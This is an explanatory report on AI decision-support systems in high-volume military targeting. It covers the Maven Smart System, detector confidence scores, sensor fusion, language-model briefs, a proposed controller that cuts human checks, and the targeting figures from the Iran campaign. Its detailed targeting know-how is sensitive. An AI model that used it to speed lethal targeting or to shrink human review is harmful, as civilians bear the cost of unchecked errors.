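# AI for high-volume military targeting and how adversaries can counter it

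## What is high-volume targeting, and which decisions does it involve?

High-volume targeting means finding, approving and striking hundreds of targets or more a day. The clearest case so far is Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the number for the first 24 hours at more than 1,000. US staffs worked at this pace with the help of AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS), which gather and analyse data and recommend actions but leave the decision to a person. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software.

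In military usage, something can be a target before anyone has decided to hit it. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines a target as an entity or object that does something for the adversary and that planners are considering for action. It can be a bridge, a person or a computer network. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* adds that a target's importance depends on how far it enables enemy actions that the commander needs to affect. Both manuals warn against "target servicing", which means working down a list just because the list and the weapons are available.

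### The targeting cycle

Armed forces organise targeting as a cycle that runs from choosing an aim, through finding, vetting and approving a target, to striking it and assessing the result. The American version has six phases, which overlap and often lead back to earlier ones. For example, when a satellite photographs a truck that carries and fires a ballistic missile in open country, most of the decisions about that truck have already been made.

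First, the joint force commander, who commands all the services' forces in the operation, sets the objectives, which might include stopping missile launches. The commander also decides how urgent launchers are, what evidence is needed to identify one, and which decisions to delegate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give mobile ballistic missiles as the typical "time-sensitive target", something a staff knows exists but cannot yet locate. Only the commander may classify a target as time-sensitive, because doing so means accepting the higher risk of a hurried attack.

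Intelligence analysts then study the enemy's missile force as a system that includes launchers, resupply vehicles, command links, weather radars, fuel stores, shelters and roads. Hitting one of the other parts may be more useful than hitting a launcher. The analysts open an electronic folder for each object. If they suspect they have misidentified an object, or that it also has civilian uses, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Next, a validation board or a similar body checks that attacking the object would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. The air, land and sea components put forward the validated targets they want attacked in a given period, and planners merge these into one ranked list.

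In the third phase, specialists work out which weapon would disable each target, how many it would take, and what harm nearby civilians might suffer. In the fourth, the commander approves, amends or rejects the ranked list, and the components assign aircraft and missiles to the targets on it. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

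The satellite's photograph matters in the fifth phase, execution, which has its own quicker cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. An analyst or a program notices the shape of a launcher. The staff decide whether to examine it further, leave it for normal planning, or dismiss it. If it is a protected object, they add it to the no-strike list, which includes hospitals, schools and religious sites. To fix the launcher, they point other sensors at it until they have a positive identification and coordinates accurate enough for a weapon, and they estimate how long it will stay in place. Sensor crews then track it. If they lose it, the staff must fix it again and may have to find it again.

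In the step that the manual calls "target", someone decides whether to attack. Operations staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the civilian harm and choose a weapon, and an authorized officer approves the engagement. Headquarters sends the order, and the firing unit keeps checking the object's identity during the attack. Afterwards, analysts judge whether the weapon hit. A confirmed miss can justify another attack at once, but other repeat attacks generally wait for the sixth phase, a fuller assessment of what the strike achieved.

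According to the Joint Chiefs, the find, fix, track and assess steps mostly require surveillance, while the target and engage steps require labour and decisions. Software that reads images faster therefore helps with only part of the cycle.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The launcher in the photograph is a case of dynamic targeting, which handles targets that appear, or that a staff identifies, too late for the current plan. Deliberate targeting handles those that planners know about early enough to schedule. The two differ in timing, and the U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. If analysts learn on Monday that a launcher is kept in a certain shed at night, planners can schedule an attack for Wednesday, and the launcher is a deliberate target even though it is mobile. A staff may also combine the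 two by fully preparing an attack on a launcher but leaving the hour open until somebody sees it.

The same general standards of care apply to deliberate and dynamic targeting, but dynamic targeting leaves less time to meet them, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that its target folders may contain less information. For deliberate targeting, US regional commands keep databases of targets for their contingency plans in peacetime, so a staff can enter a war with a long list. Striking a thousand targets on the first day therefore doesn't prove that people or software found a thousand targets that day.

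### Detection, nomination, approval, strike

Public figures about AI and targeting run together four different counts.

| Count | What has happened | In the case of the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A person or program has marked something in sensor data as a possible military object | Three satellite passes over one truck can yield three detections |
| Nomination | A person or an AI-DSS has proposed that the object be considered for attack | The truck goes forward as one proposal |
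| Approval | An officer with the authority to do so has agreed to the attack | The truck may drive away before anyone fires |
| Strike | Forces have attacked | Two missiles at one truck may enter the statistics as one strike or as two |

Even US doctrine uses the word "nomination" for two different steps. Analysts make a "target development nomination" when they first identify an object, before anyone has validated it. Components later nominate targets from the validated lists. A total of nominations may therefore include objects that no board has reviewed.

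Press reports on the Iran campaign show how easily targets and strikes can be confused. On 11 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, gave a progress figure in a video. WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says* reported it as 5,500 targets, while *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) gave it as 5,500 strikes. The two counts would match only if every target took exactly one strike, and US doctrine expects some targets to need several actions. Neither figure shows how many targets an AI-DSS nominated, which one would need to know to judge the software's part.

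### Software that advises and weapons that choose

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish these weapons from AI-enabled decision support systems (AI-DSS) in two ways. Autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase, whereas an AI-DSS can help with tasks from drawing up target lists to assessing damage. An autonomous weapon also carries out a decision that people made beforehand in general terms, such as to attack radars of a certain type in a certain area, while an AI-DSS gives its output to a person who then decides whether to attack a particular radar.

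A system with a human "in the loop" waits for a person to act before it uses force, while one with a human "on the loop" proceeds by itself as a person watches and can stop it. The American Patriot air-defence system can work both ways. In manual mode, the operator must order the engagement. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself, and an operator who supervises it is on the loop. Blanchard and Bruun therefore doubt that systems can always be sorted into fixed classes, because the settings and the orders matter as much as the machine.

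Officially, AI's role in the Iran campaign is advisory. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper said in the March video, as DefenseScoop reported. *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (New Kerala, 2026) quotes him telling a Pentagon briefing in April that humans "are always in the loop". Cooper is describing his own command, and even if his account is accurate, it doesn't establish how much a person examines before approving a target.

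Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, use the word "support" cautiously because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when in some cases the software appears to weaken it. One way this can happen is through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. A program that ranks targets also influences which ones its user looks at.

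How much this matters depends on what the software does. Labelling a truck in a photograph is a different task from proposing an attack on it, even if one platform does both. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI decision-support systems that process intelligence from those that nominate targets, and argues that a criticism of one kind may not apply to another.

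### Three measures of error

Suppose a region holds 100 launchers and the software flags 120 vehicles, of which 90 are launchers. The other 30, perhaps fuel tankers, are false positives, meaning objects wrongly labelled as targets. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, here 90 out of 120, or 75 per cent. Recall is the share of real targets that the software flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. Raising one usually lowers the other. If the operators set the software to flag only its surest matches, it will flag fewer tankers but miss more launchers.

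In an autonomous weapon, a false positive leads directly to an attack unless something intervenes. Blanchard and Bruun stress that a false positive from an AI-DSS does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. How many of those 30 tankers are attacked therefore depends on the quality of the human check.

### The three legal duties

An attack can be unlawful even if its target is correctly labeled. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, places three duties on whoever plans or orders a strike. These duties are set out most fully in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts all three duties as binding on its forces.

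Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. In the example, the attacker must determine whether the truck is a launcher or a tanker.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Even if the truck is certainly a launcher, this rule may forbid attacking it because it stands beside a block of flats. Precision and recall are irrelevant to this judgement. The staff estimate casualties, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding such cases "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

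The duty to take precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, warn them where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that they were wrong about the target or that the harm would be excessive. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A launcher that may fire within minutes allows less checking than a warehouse that has stood in the same place for ten years. High-volume targeting raises the harder question of whether a long target list can also justify less checking.

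### Why the number matters

These duties apply to each strike separately, so the work of meeting them grows with the target list. If, for illustration, a proper check took one person half an hour, ten targets would take five hours and a thousand would take 500, which would require more than sixty people each working an eight-hour shift. Some targets share evidence, but the staff, hours and weapons available do not necessarily grow at the same rate as the list.

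US doctrine already rationed vetting, surveillance and strikes before the current AI systems arrived. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because that would strain the intelligence agencies and divert attention from the risky cases, so somebody must identify those cases before vetting begins. They also note that demand for surveillance has generally exceeded supply. When a draft list holds more targets than the available forces can attack, planners draw a "cut line" across it, and targets below the line will probably wait.

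AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) reduce the number of people needed to produce a target list. In a demonstration of the Maven Smart System, a team of 20 did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If the same 20 people must also check the results, each is responsible for a hundred times as many targets as each person was in 2003.

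## How does an AI targeting system turn sensor data into targets?

The Maven Smart System (MSS) gathers data from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted signals and documents, and marks possible military objects in that data. Its users can take an object from first detection to strike order on one screen. People accept or reject the markings and approve the attacks. MSS is part of a wider Pentagon programme called Maven, which also produces automatic target recognition software, which detects and labels military objects in images, video or radar data. Analysts and officers use MSS to work with the results.

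Most public knowledge of MSS comes from demonstrations by the Pentagon and Palantir, from unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, and from the journalist Katrina Manson. A demonstration can show that a function exists, but it provides little evidence of how well the function works in a war. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is based instead on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on an exercise that Probasco's team attended in June 2023, though she deliberately leaves out operational details.

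### Project Maven since 2017

Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up Project Maven in 2017, and Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence colonel, ran it from day to day. Google worked on the first software for analysing drone video but decided not to renew its contract in 2018 after employees protested. Cukor then persuaded Palantir to build the display that became MSS, Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). She concludes from her reporting that Maven was intended for targeting, although officials said publicly in those years that it had nothing to do with targeting. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed MSS for artillery and air strikes in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. A five-year contract in May 2024 extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to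 Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg announced in a memo that MSS would become a program of record, a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget, and moved its oversight to the Chief Digital and AI Office.

### From data feed to detection

The satellite photograph of the missile launcher in open country enters MSS alongside data from many other sources. At this first step, the software mostly does clerical work, bringing the data together. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, by Manson's count, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. Many sensors produce data in formats that other systems cannot use. Before MSS, analysts had to consult several terminals and sometimes carried printouts between them. Cukor has said that his people spent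 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Next, a computer-vision model searches the photograph for shapes that resemble those in its training examples. If it finds a match, a yellow box appears around the vehicle on the analyst's screen. The 18th Airborne's version includes models for still images, video and synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud. Users can choose which models to run.

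Project Maven's first detectors worked poorly when it tried them at a base in Somalia. They processed drone video one frame at a time, and a model might detect a person in one frame and miss them in the next, so the boxes it drew around people flickered. Boxes also appeared around almost everything else, and the analysts soon stopped using the software. The team sent someone experienced in drone analysis to work beside them and adjust the software. One question was whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Eventually a model marked a person hiding in bushes whom the analysts had missed, but Manson says the software remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

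### What a confidence score means

A detector attaches a confidence score to each label. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, explains the usual way to calculate these scores. The last layer of a neural network produces one raw number for each kind of object it has learned, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into scores that add up to one. Softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each raw number, then divides each result by the total. If the raw numbers are 4 for "launcher", 2 for "tanker" and 1 for "bus", the scores are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

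Operators choose a threshold, and the software flags only the objects that score above it. The table below extends the earlier invented example of a region with 100 launchers, which is the middle row. It assumes that an analyst needs five minutes to check each flagged vehicle.

| Threshold | Vehicles flagged | Real launchers | False positives | Launchers missed | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
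| 0.9 | 60 | 57 | 3 | 43 | 5 hours |
| 0.7 | 120 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 10 hours |
| 0.4 | 400 | 98 | 302 | 2 | 33 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 finds eight more launchers but adds 23 hours of checking, which is more than a staff with one analyst and a few spare hours can do. Raising the threshold to 0.9 saves time and removes most of the false positives, but it leaves 43 launchers unmarked.

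Analysts can reject a false positive because it appears on their screen, but they can find a missed launcher only by searching images that the software left unmarked. Lowrance and colleagues recommend spot-checking these images regularly and adding any missed targets to the training data. These checks use up some of the labour that the detector was supposed to save.

A score of 0.84 means "right 84 times in 100" only if testers have compared the model's scores with the truth and found that they match. Softmax only makes the scores add up to one. If a model that has learned only launchers, tankers and buses is given an image of a mobile crane, it must still divide the score among those three, and "launcher" may receive most of it.

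Scores also become less reliable when conditions change. Lowrance and colleagues give the example of a model trained on summer photographs of exposed vehicles that then has to classify half-hidden ones in winter. When the weather shifted and the 18th Airborne's algorithms became less accurate, soldiers asked the developers, who worked in 90-day cycles alongside the exercises, to improve the software. Probasco also reports that operators switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. Manson says sea spray on a camera lens could make an algorithm lose track of a ship.

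### Combining sensors and checking the result

A yellow box around a truck is weak grounds for an attack, so the analyst looks for other evidence. MSS puts data from different sources on one map, so the analyst can move from the photograph to a radar image or an intercepted signal from the same place. Analysts call this combination of sources sensor fusion.

In the middle row of the table, 90 launchers and 30 tankers are above the threshold. A listening aircraft might pick up a certain military radio signal near 80 per cent of these launchers but only 10 per cent of the tankers. If the staff keep only the vehicles with both a box and a signal, they keep 72 launchers and 3 tankers. Precision rises from 75 to 96 per cent, but recall falls from 90 to 72 per cent because some real launchers were silent.

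The gain depends on the two sensors making different mistakes. If the tankers usually park beside the launchers, the aircraft may pick up the signal near 80 per cent of the tankers too. The staff then keep 72 launchers and 24 tankers, so precision is still 75 per cent, and they have dropped 18 launchers from the list without improving it. Two feeds that agree may look like strong evidence on a map even when they share a source of error.

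The analyst then accepts or rejects the software's label. CSIS calls this review "quick and straightforward" and concludes that MSS can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. Its supporting figures cover speed, output and staffing, but not how often analysts catch a wrong label.

### Choosing a weapon

After the analyst accepts the label, a user can select the launcher and ask which aircraft or missile battery could strike it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, MSS lists the options and compares their distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm ranks them and the user picks one.

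A person could do this easily for one target, but when there are many, the best choice for each target may not be the best for the whole list. Suppose aircraft A can reach the first launcher in 5 minutes and the second in 6, while aircraft B needs 7 minutes for the first and 30 for the second. If A goes to the first launcher, B takes half an hour to reach the second, which is free to move in the meantime. Sending A to the second and B to the first puts both under attack within 7 minutes. A computer can compare thousands of such combinations, which is why Lowrance and colleagues consider this step well suited to automation.

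The ranking can reflect only what is in the data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that the war with Iran had shown a need for better visibility of munitions stocks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Without current stock figures, an algorithm could recommend the fastest missile even when only a few are left.

Officers must also make sure the weapon will not hit friendly troops, aircraft or protected places on its way. The Army already had a digital system that compares a planned artillery strike with the boundaries and no-fire areas on file. Lowrance and colleagues note that officers usually confirm the result with airspace managers anyway, probably because they doubt the files are up to date. Better algorithms would not remove that doubt unless they also received live positions of friendly forces.

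### Approval and the strike

MSS then sends the request up the chain of command from the analyst to the decision-maker, and on to the firing unit, with a person giving the approval. The software can also restrict data and change the display according to each user's role and security clearance, so the officer who approves the strike may not see the same data or display as the analyst who checked the evidence.

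In 2023 and 2024, the people developing MSS described to Manson a decision cycle in which a human took part at six points. With MSS, computers replaced the human at three of those points, and the human became a supervisor at another. A person still made the final decision to strike. Work told her that he thought of software that finds targets and pairs them with weapons as "autonomy at rest", and of robots as "autonomy on the move". The remaining human steps are therefore a matter of policy and design, and the Pentagon could automate more of them.

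Even if a target is correctly detected and chosen, the strike can go wrong when the coordinates are passed to the weapon. Manson describes a 2001 strike in Afghanistan in which the battery ran out in a device US troops were using. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans.

During and after the attack, users watch the site through drone or satellite feeds, and MSS stores the analysts' damage assessments.

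### What language models add

Computer-vision models label images, while large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge collections of text and code, can answer questions and write summaries. Palantir connects LLMs to MSS through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. According to the documents CSIS reviewed, one tool works on files that users upload, another gives assistants access to an organisation's own information, and a third lets people build LLM functions without writing code.

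One use is reading text reports, so that an analyst can ask in ordinary language which ones mention launchers near a certain town and get a summary. UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, citing Defense News, reports that Pentagon officials say MSS processes about six million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading that much would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days.

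Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that LLMs can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. For example, a fuel lorry might arrive at the same shed an hour before a launcher leaves it. He added that LLMs can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft courses of action.

There is little public evidence of how well this works, and the two examples here are demonstrations by a vendor, Palantir. In a 2023 video, an analyst asks an assistant about enemy forces, receives several proposed plans and sends one forward, but the scenario is invented and the features were ones Palantir was then planning. In a March 2026 blog post, the company described assistants that recommend next steps based on drone detections.

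People familiar with the technology told the BBC that officials fed satellite and drone imagery from Maven into LLMs for tasks such as identifying potential targets (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). One source, who had seen a Palantir demonstration, said officials often used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. If these accounts are right, LLMs help nominate targets as well as sort intelligence.

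LLMs also make errors that a detector does not. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, gives the example of the word "destroy" in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In targeting, destroying an object means leaving it unable to do its main job for the rest of the mission. A general-purpose LLM may take the word to mean heavy physical damage, and might then recommend the wrong weapon or report a launcher as destroyed when its crew could repair it by evening. Crifasi wants developers to train such models on military vocabulary and combine them with fixed rules and models of weapons effects. He bases his argument on how LLMs work and gives no error rates from MSS.

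When an LLM summarizes reports, it can add a claim that none of them contains or leave out a doubt that one of them included. Suppose the detector gives the truck a score of 0.71 and an analyst adds the note "possibly a tanker". If the LLM's brief mentions only a launcher at the site, the approving officer cannot tell that the identification was uncertain. The LLM might also count three satellite passes over the same truck as three launchers. If a detector mislabels the tankers at a depot as launchers every morning, an LLM looking for patterns may report regular launcher activity there.

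A user can check a yellow box against the image beneath it, but has to go back to the sources to check a sentence in a brief. MSS may make this easier, since people told Manson that the system tags every piece of data and lets users trace it. An officer with hundreds of briefs to read must still find time to check the sources.

### Which language models MSS uses now

Anthropic's Claude was the first LLM in MSS, and US forces used it during the Iran campaign. In February 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven users had since tried newer versions of OpenAI's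 ChatGPT and liked them better, and had found xAI's Grok faster than either.

The BBC's sources, however, said that the Pentagon was still using Claude in the week before 5 October, including in operations against Iran, and several said that Maven was one way staff accessed it. On 5 October a Pentagon official said that all use had ended. Later that month, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the department now relied on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models with public parameters, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

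The evidence therefore best supports OpenAI and xAI models as the ones now used in MSS, because Michael spoke about Maven users specifically. Sankar spoke about the department as a whole, and he works for the company that sells the platform. The date of the change is less certain than its direction, which is away from Claude. Claude's mistakes in MSS are also only a partial guide to the present system, since another model may leave out or misstate different things.

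### Letting a controller decide what people check

If analysts must check every detection, a fast detector produces a long queue. To shorten it, Lowrance and colleagues at the US Army War College propose a controller that decides for each target how many of the steps need explicit human checking. The 18th Airborne Corps supported their paper.

The controller uses two numbers between 0 and 100, the model's confidence in the detection and the commander's risk tolerance, which is set with something like a dial. A commander might lower the risk tolerance in a city full of civilians and raise it in open country or when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. Other inputs, such as the likely harm to civilians, could come later.

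The design uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. In one example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 as half "moderate" and half "high". Nine rules cover the possible combinations of confidence and risk tolerance, with the most human involvement when both are low and the least when both are high.

In the example, four of the nine rules apply at once, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The controller counts minimum involvement as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1, and takes the weighted average. If two of the four rules call for moderate involvement, one for maximum and one for minimum, the result is 0.5. A result below 0.25 leads to minimum involvement, one above 0.75 to maximum, and anything else to moderate. Averaging keeps the result from jumping when confidence moves from 65 to 67, but the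 involvement level still changes abruptly at 0.25 and 0.75.

Under maximum human involvement, a person must verify the software's output at every step before the target moves to the next. Under moderate involvement, a person must inspect the target only if the detection score or the assessment of risk to friendly forces and civilians fails a strict threshold. Otherwise, it moves to the next step automatically. Under minimum involvement, the software handles every step before the last. At all three levels, a human officer makes the final check and authorises the strike. The proposal aims to prevent a queue at this last step by giving several officers this authority and letting busy headquarters pass targets to others.

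The proposal states explicitly how much to check each target, which is better than letting tired analysts decide what to skip. Its main weakness is its reliance on the detector's confidence score. A mobile crane that the detector mislabels "launcher" with a score of 95 will receive fewer checks than a real launcher with a score of 60. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and they rely on the final officer to catch them. But under minimum involvement, that officer is the first person to examine the target and works from information that software has prepared.

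The controller had not been tested, and the paper suggests experiments as the next step. It also suggests that a later version could learn how much checking to require by tracking whether people had corrected its earlier decisions. That would work only if people reliably noticed the mistakes. If an officer approved the crane as a launcher and nobody found out, the controller would record a success and might require even less checking the next time.

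## How many targets have militaries struck with AI support, and how much was due to AI?

The two best-known figures about AI and targeting come from the 18th Airborne Corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, where a team of 20 matched a 2003 staff of 2,000, and from the war in Iran, where US forces struck 13,000 targets. Neither figure shows how many strikes would not have happened without AI.

### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

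In the first exercise, in late 2020, soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. They passed the data to a Marine missile system, which struck the tank. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the handover took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. In August 2024 the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, said it now took less than one minute. This improvement is in passing a target between systems after someone has found it, and an inflatable tank in the open is a poor test of finding real tanks.

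Later exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. After the October 2021 exercise, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI targeting, said that decisions that might have taken five hours now took one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By December 2025, the corps was using the exercises to test drones and defences against them while sharing targeting data through MSS (St Clair, 2025, *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*).

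The comparison with 2003 rests on a short passage by Probasco, who wrote in 2024 that the corps had matched "the performance" of the time-critical targeting cell in Iraq. She did not define performance, which could mean the number of targets handled per hour, the time from detection to strike, or the share of targets that were real. A team could match the old cell on one of these while doing worse on another. She gives no source for the comparison, or for her remark that many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history. The corps shared MSS data with her team, so somebody may have measured the match, but her paper does not include the measurement.

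The two headcounts may also cover different people. Probasco counts roughly 20 people in the corps's cell, but says the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, which could include analysts who supported it from elsewhere. Her team saw several company engineers working beside the soldiers at an exercise. If the 2,000 include supporters and the 20 do not, the reduction in staff is less than a hundredfold.

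The finding looks better supported than it is because several sources repeat it. CSET restated it in 2026 and cited only Probasco's paper, and CSIS quotes the same passage. The Wall Street Journal also attributes it to her, according to The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*. Together these count as one piece of evidence, which makes it likely that MSS saves a lot of labour but can't support a precise ratio.

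Scarlet Dragon also produced the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. In the third exercise, O'Callaghan's team tested how many targets it could detect in an hour. The detections "absolutely flooded" the people who had to act on them, he told Federal News Network, and the team concluded that it should count decisions instead. Probasco later reported that Army leaders hoped firing units could make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, which she said included both choosing targets and dismissing them.

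Others changed the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour when they repeated it. The Army Times headline referred to targets that small teams might "probe" rather than decisions. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes an existing system that can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour for strikes, although the goal was about how quickly people could make decisions. Neither Probasco nor Cogbill reported that anyone had reached it. If a cell of 20 people shared the work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

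### Ukraine

The 18th Airborne Corps also used MSS to help Ukraine find targets. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the corps sent people to support a targeting cell under US European Command. The algorithms at first performed poorly with snow and tanks. The cell gathered more satellite images and asked the companies to retrain the models overnight, using pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, as Katrina Manson recounts in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

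The Americans passed what they called "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, avoiding the word "target" so as not to appear to be fighting Russia themselves. These often included an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. The corps passed on 70 on some days and 267 on its record day, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. The Ukrainians decided what to attack, and the figures do not show how many of the points they hit. In one case that Manson described in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), they hit a suspected mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans told them about it.

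Comparable daily figures for Russia's or Ukraine's AI-supported targeting do not appear to be public. Manson expects each country to produce about four million drones in 2026, but production figures don't show how many targets the drones hit or how many of them use AI.

### The Iran campaign

US Central Command (CENTCOM) published running totals of targets struck in Iran. It announced more than 1,000 for the first 24 hours, and WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* reported the next total. CSIS's *$3.7 Billion*, an estimate of the war's cost, quotes Admiral Cooper's figure of nearly 2,000 in less than 100 hours. The last three totals in the table come from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (6 April 2026). The right-hand column divides each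 increase by the number of days it took.

| Time since the start | Total targets struck | Approximate daily average since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | More than 1,250 | 250 |
| About 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | 350 |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | 450 |
| 29 days | More than 11,000 | 310 |
| 38 days | More than 13,000 | 220 |

The whole campaign averaged about 342 targets a day, and the first day had roughly three times that many. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* described a "sustainable pace" of 300 to 500 targets a day. The pace may have dropped below that range in the last nine days, but the totals are too coarse to prove it. If CENTCOM rounded both totals down to the nearest thousand, the true average for those days could be anywhere from 110 to 330.

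These totals don't include detections, nominations or approvals, so an outsider can't tell how many proposals CENTCOM's staff rejected. The totals are also CENTCOM's own, and a struck target was not necessarily legitimate, since the first day's strikes hit a school in Minab.

Other official and independent figures count munitions or flights. Cooper said US forces had used "more than 2,000 munitions" on the first 2,000 targets, or about one each. CSIS notes that US forces needed about 1.5 per target in the first month of the 2003 Iraq war, and that NATO needed 1.3 in Libya. FPRI's *Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) gives about 5,197 munitions, but for the whole US-led coalition. CENTCOM counted more than 11,000 "combat flights" by day 29, while the White House reported over 10,200 "air sorties" for all 38 days, according to Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury*. The two presumably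 define a flight differently.

Israel, which had already used AI to find targets in Gaza, was bombing Iran at the same time. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm from air strikes, conservatively estimated that the US and Israel together struck 1,000 targets a day at first. It assumed that Israel kept striking 500 targets a day, the number Israel had announced for its first day. This joint daily average is separate from CENTCOM's claim that US forces alone struck 1,000 targets on the first day.

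### Reported capacity

According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson reports that MSS could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had LLMs and 5,000 with them. Her book also quotes an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who credited LLMs with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. The two claims may rest on one estimate, since both describe a fivefold increase from LLMs. GZERO Media does not specify whether "processing" a target means detecting it, nominating it or taking it through to approval.

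If the software's capacity of 1,000 or 5,000 targets a day covers every step through approval, the Iran campaign's 342 targets a day used about a third of the smaller capacity and 7 per cent of the larger one. Something other than the software's capacity then limited the campaign, and raising that capacity from 1,000 to 5,000 would not by itself have added any strikes. If the capacity figures cover only detection, little can be inferred from them about strikes, because the remaining steps depend on people and weapons.

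### What else explains 13,000 strikes

US forces fired about 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the first month, according to a CSIS count reported in Stars and Stripes (2026). They fired 288 in the 42 days of the 1991 Gulf War. US bombers flew 62 sorties, some of them round trips from the United States that lasted more than 30 hours.

Iran's air defences were also weak and grew weaker during the campaign. This let aircraft fly closer and drop cheaper guided bombs instead of using scarce long-range missiles, according to Small Wars Journal. The same article attributes the slower pace after the first day to aircraft maintenance, crew rest and the time it takes to develop targets. AI might shorten target development, but it doesn't reduce the rest that crews need.

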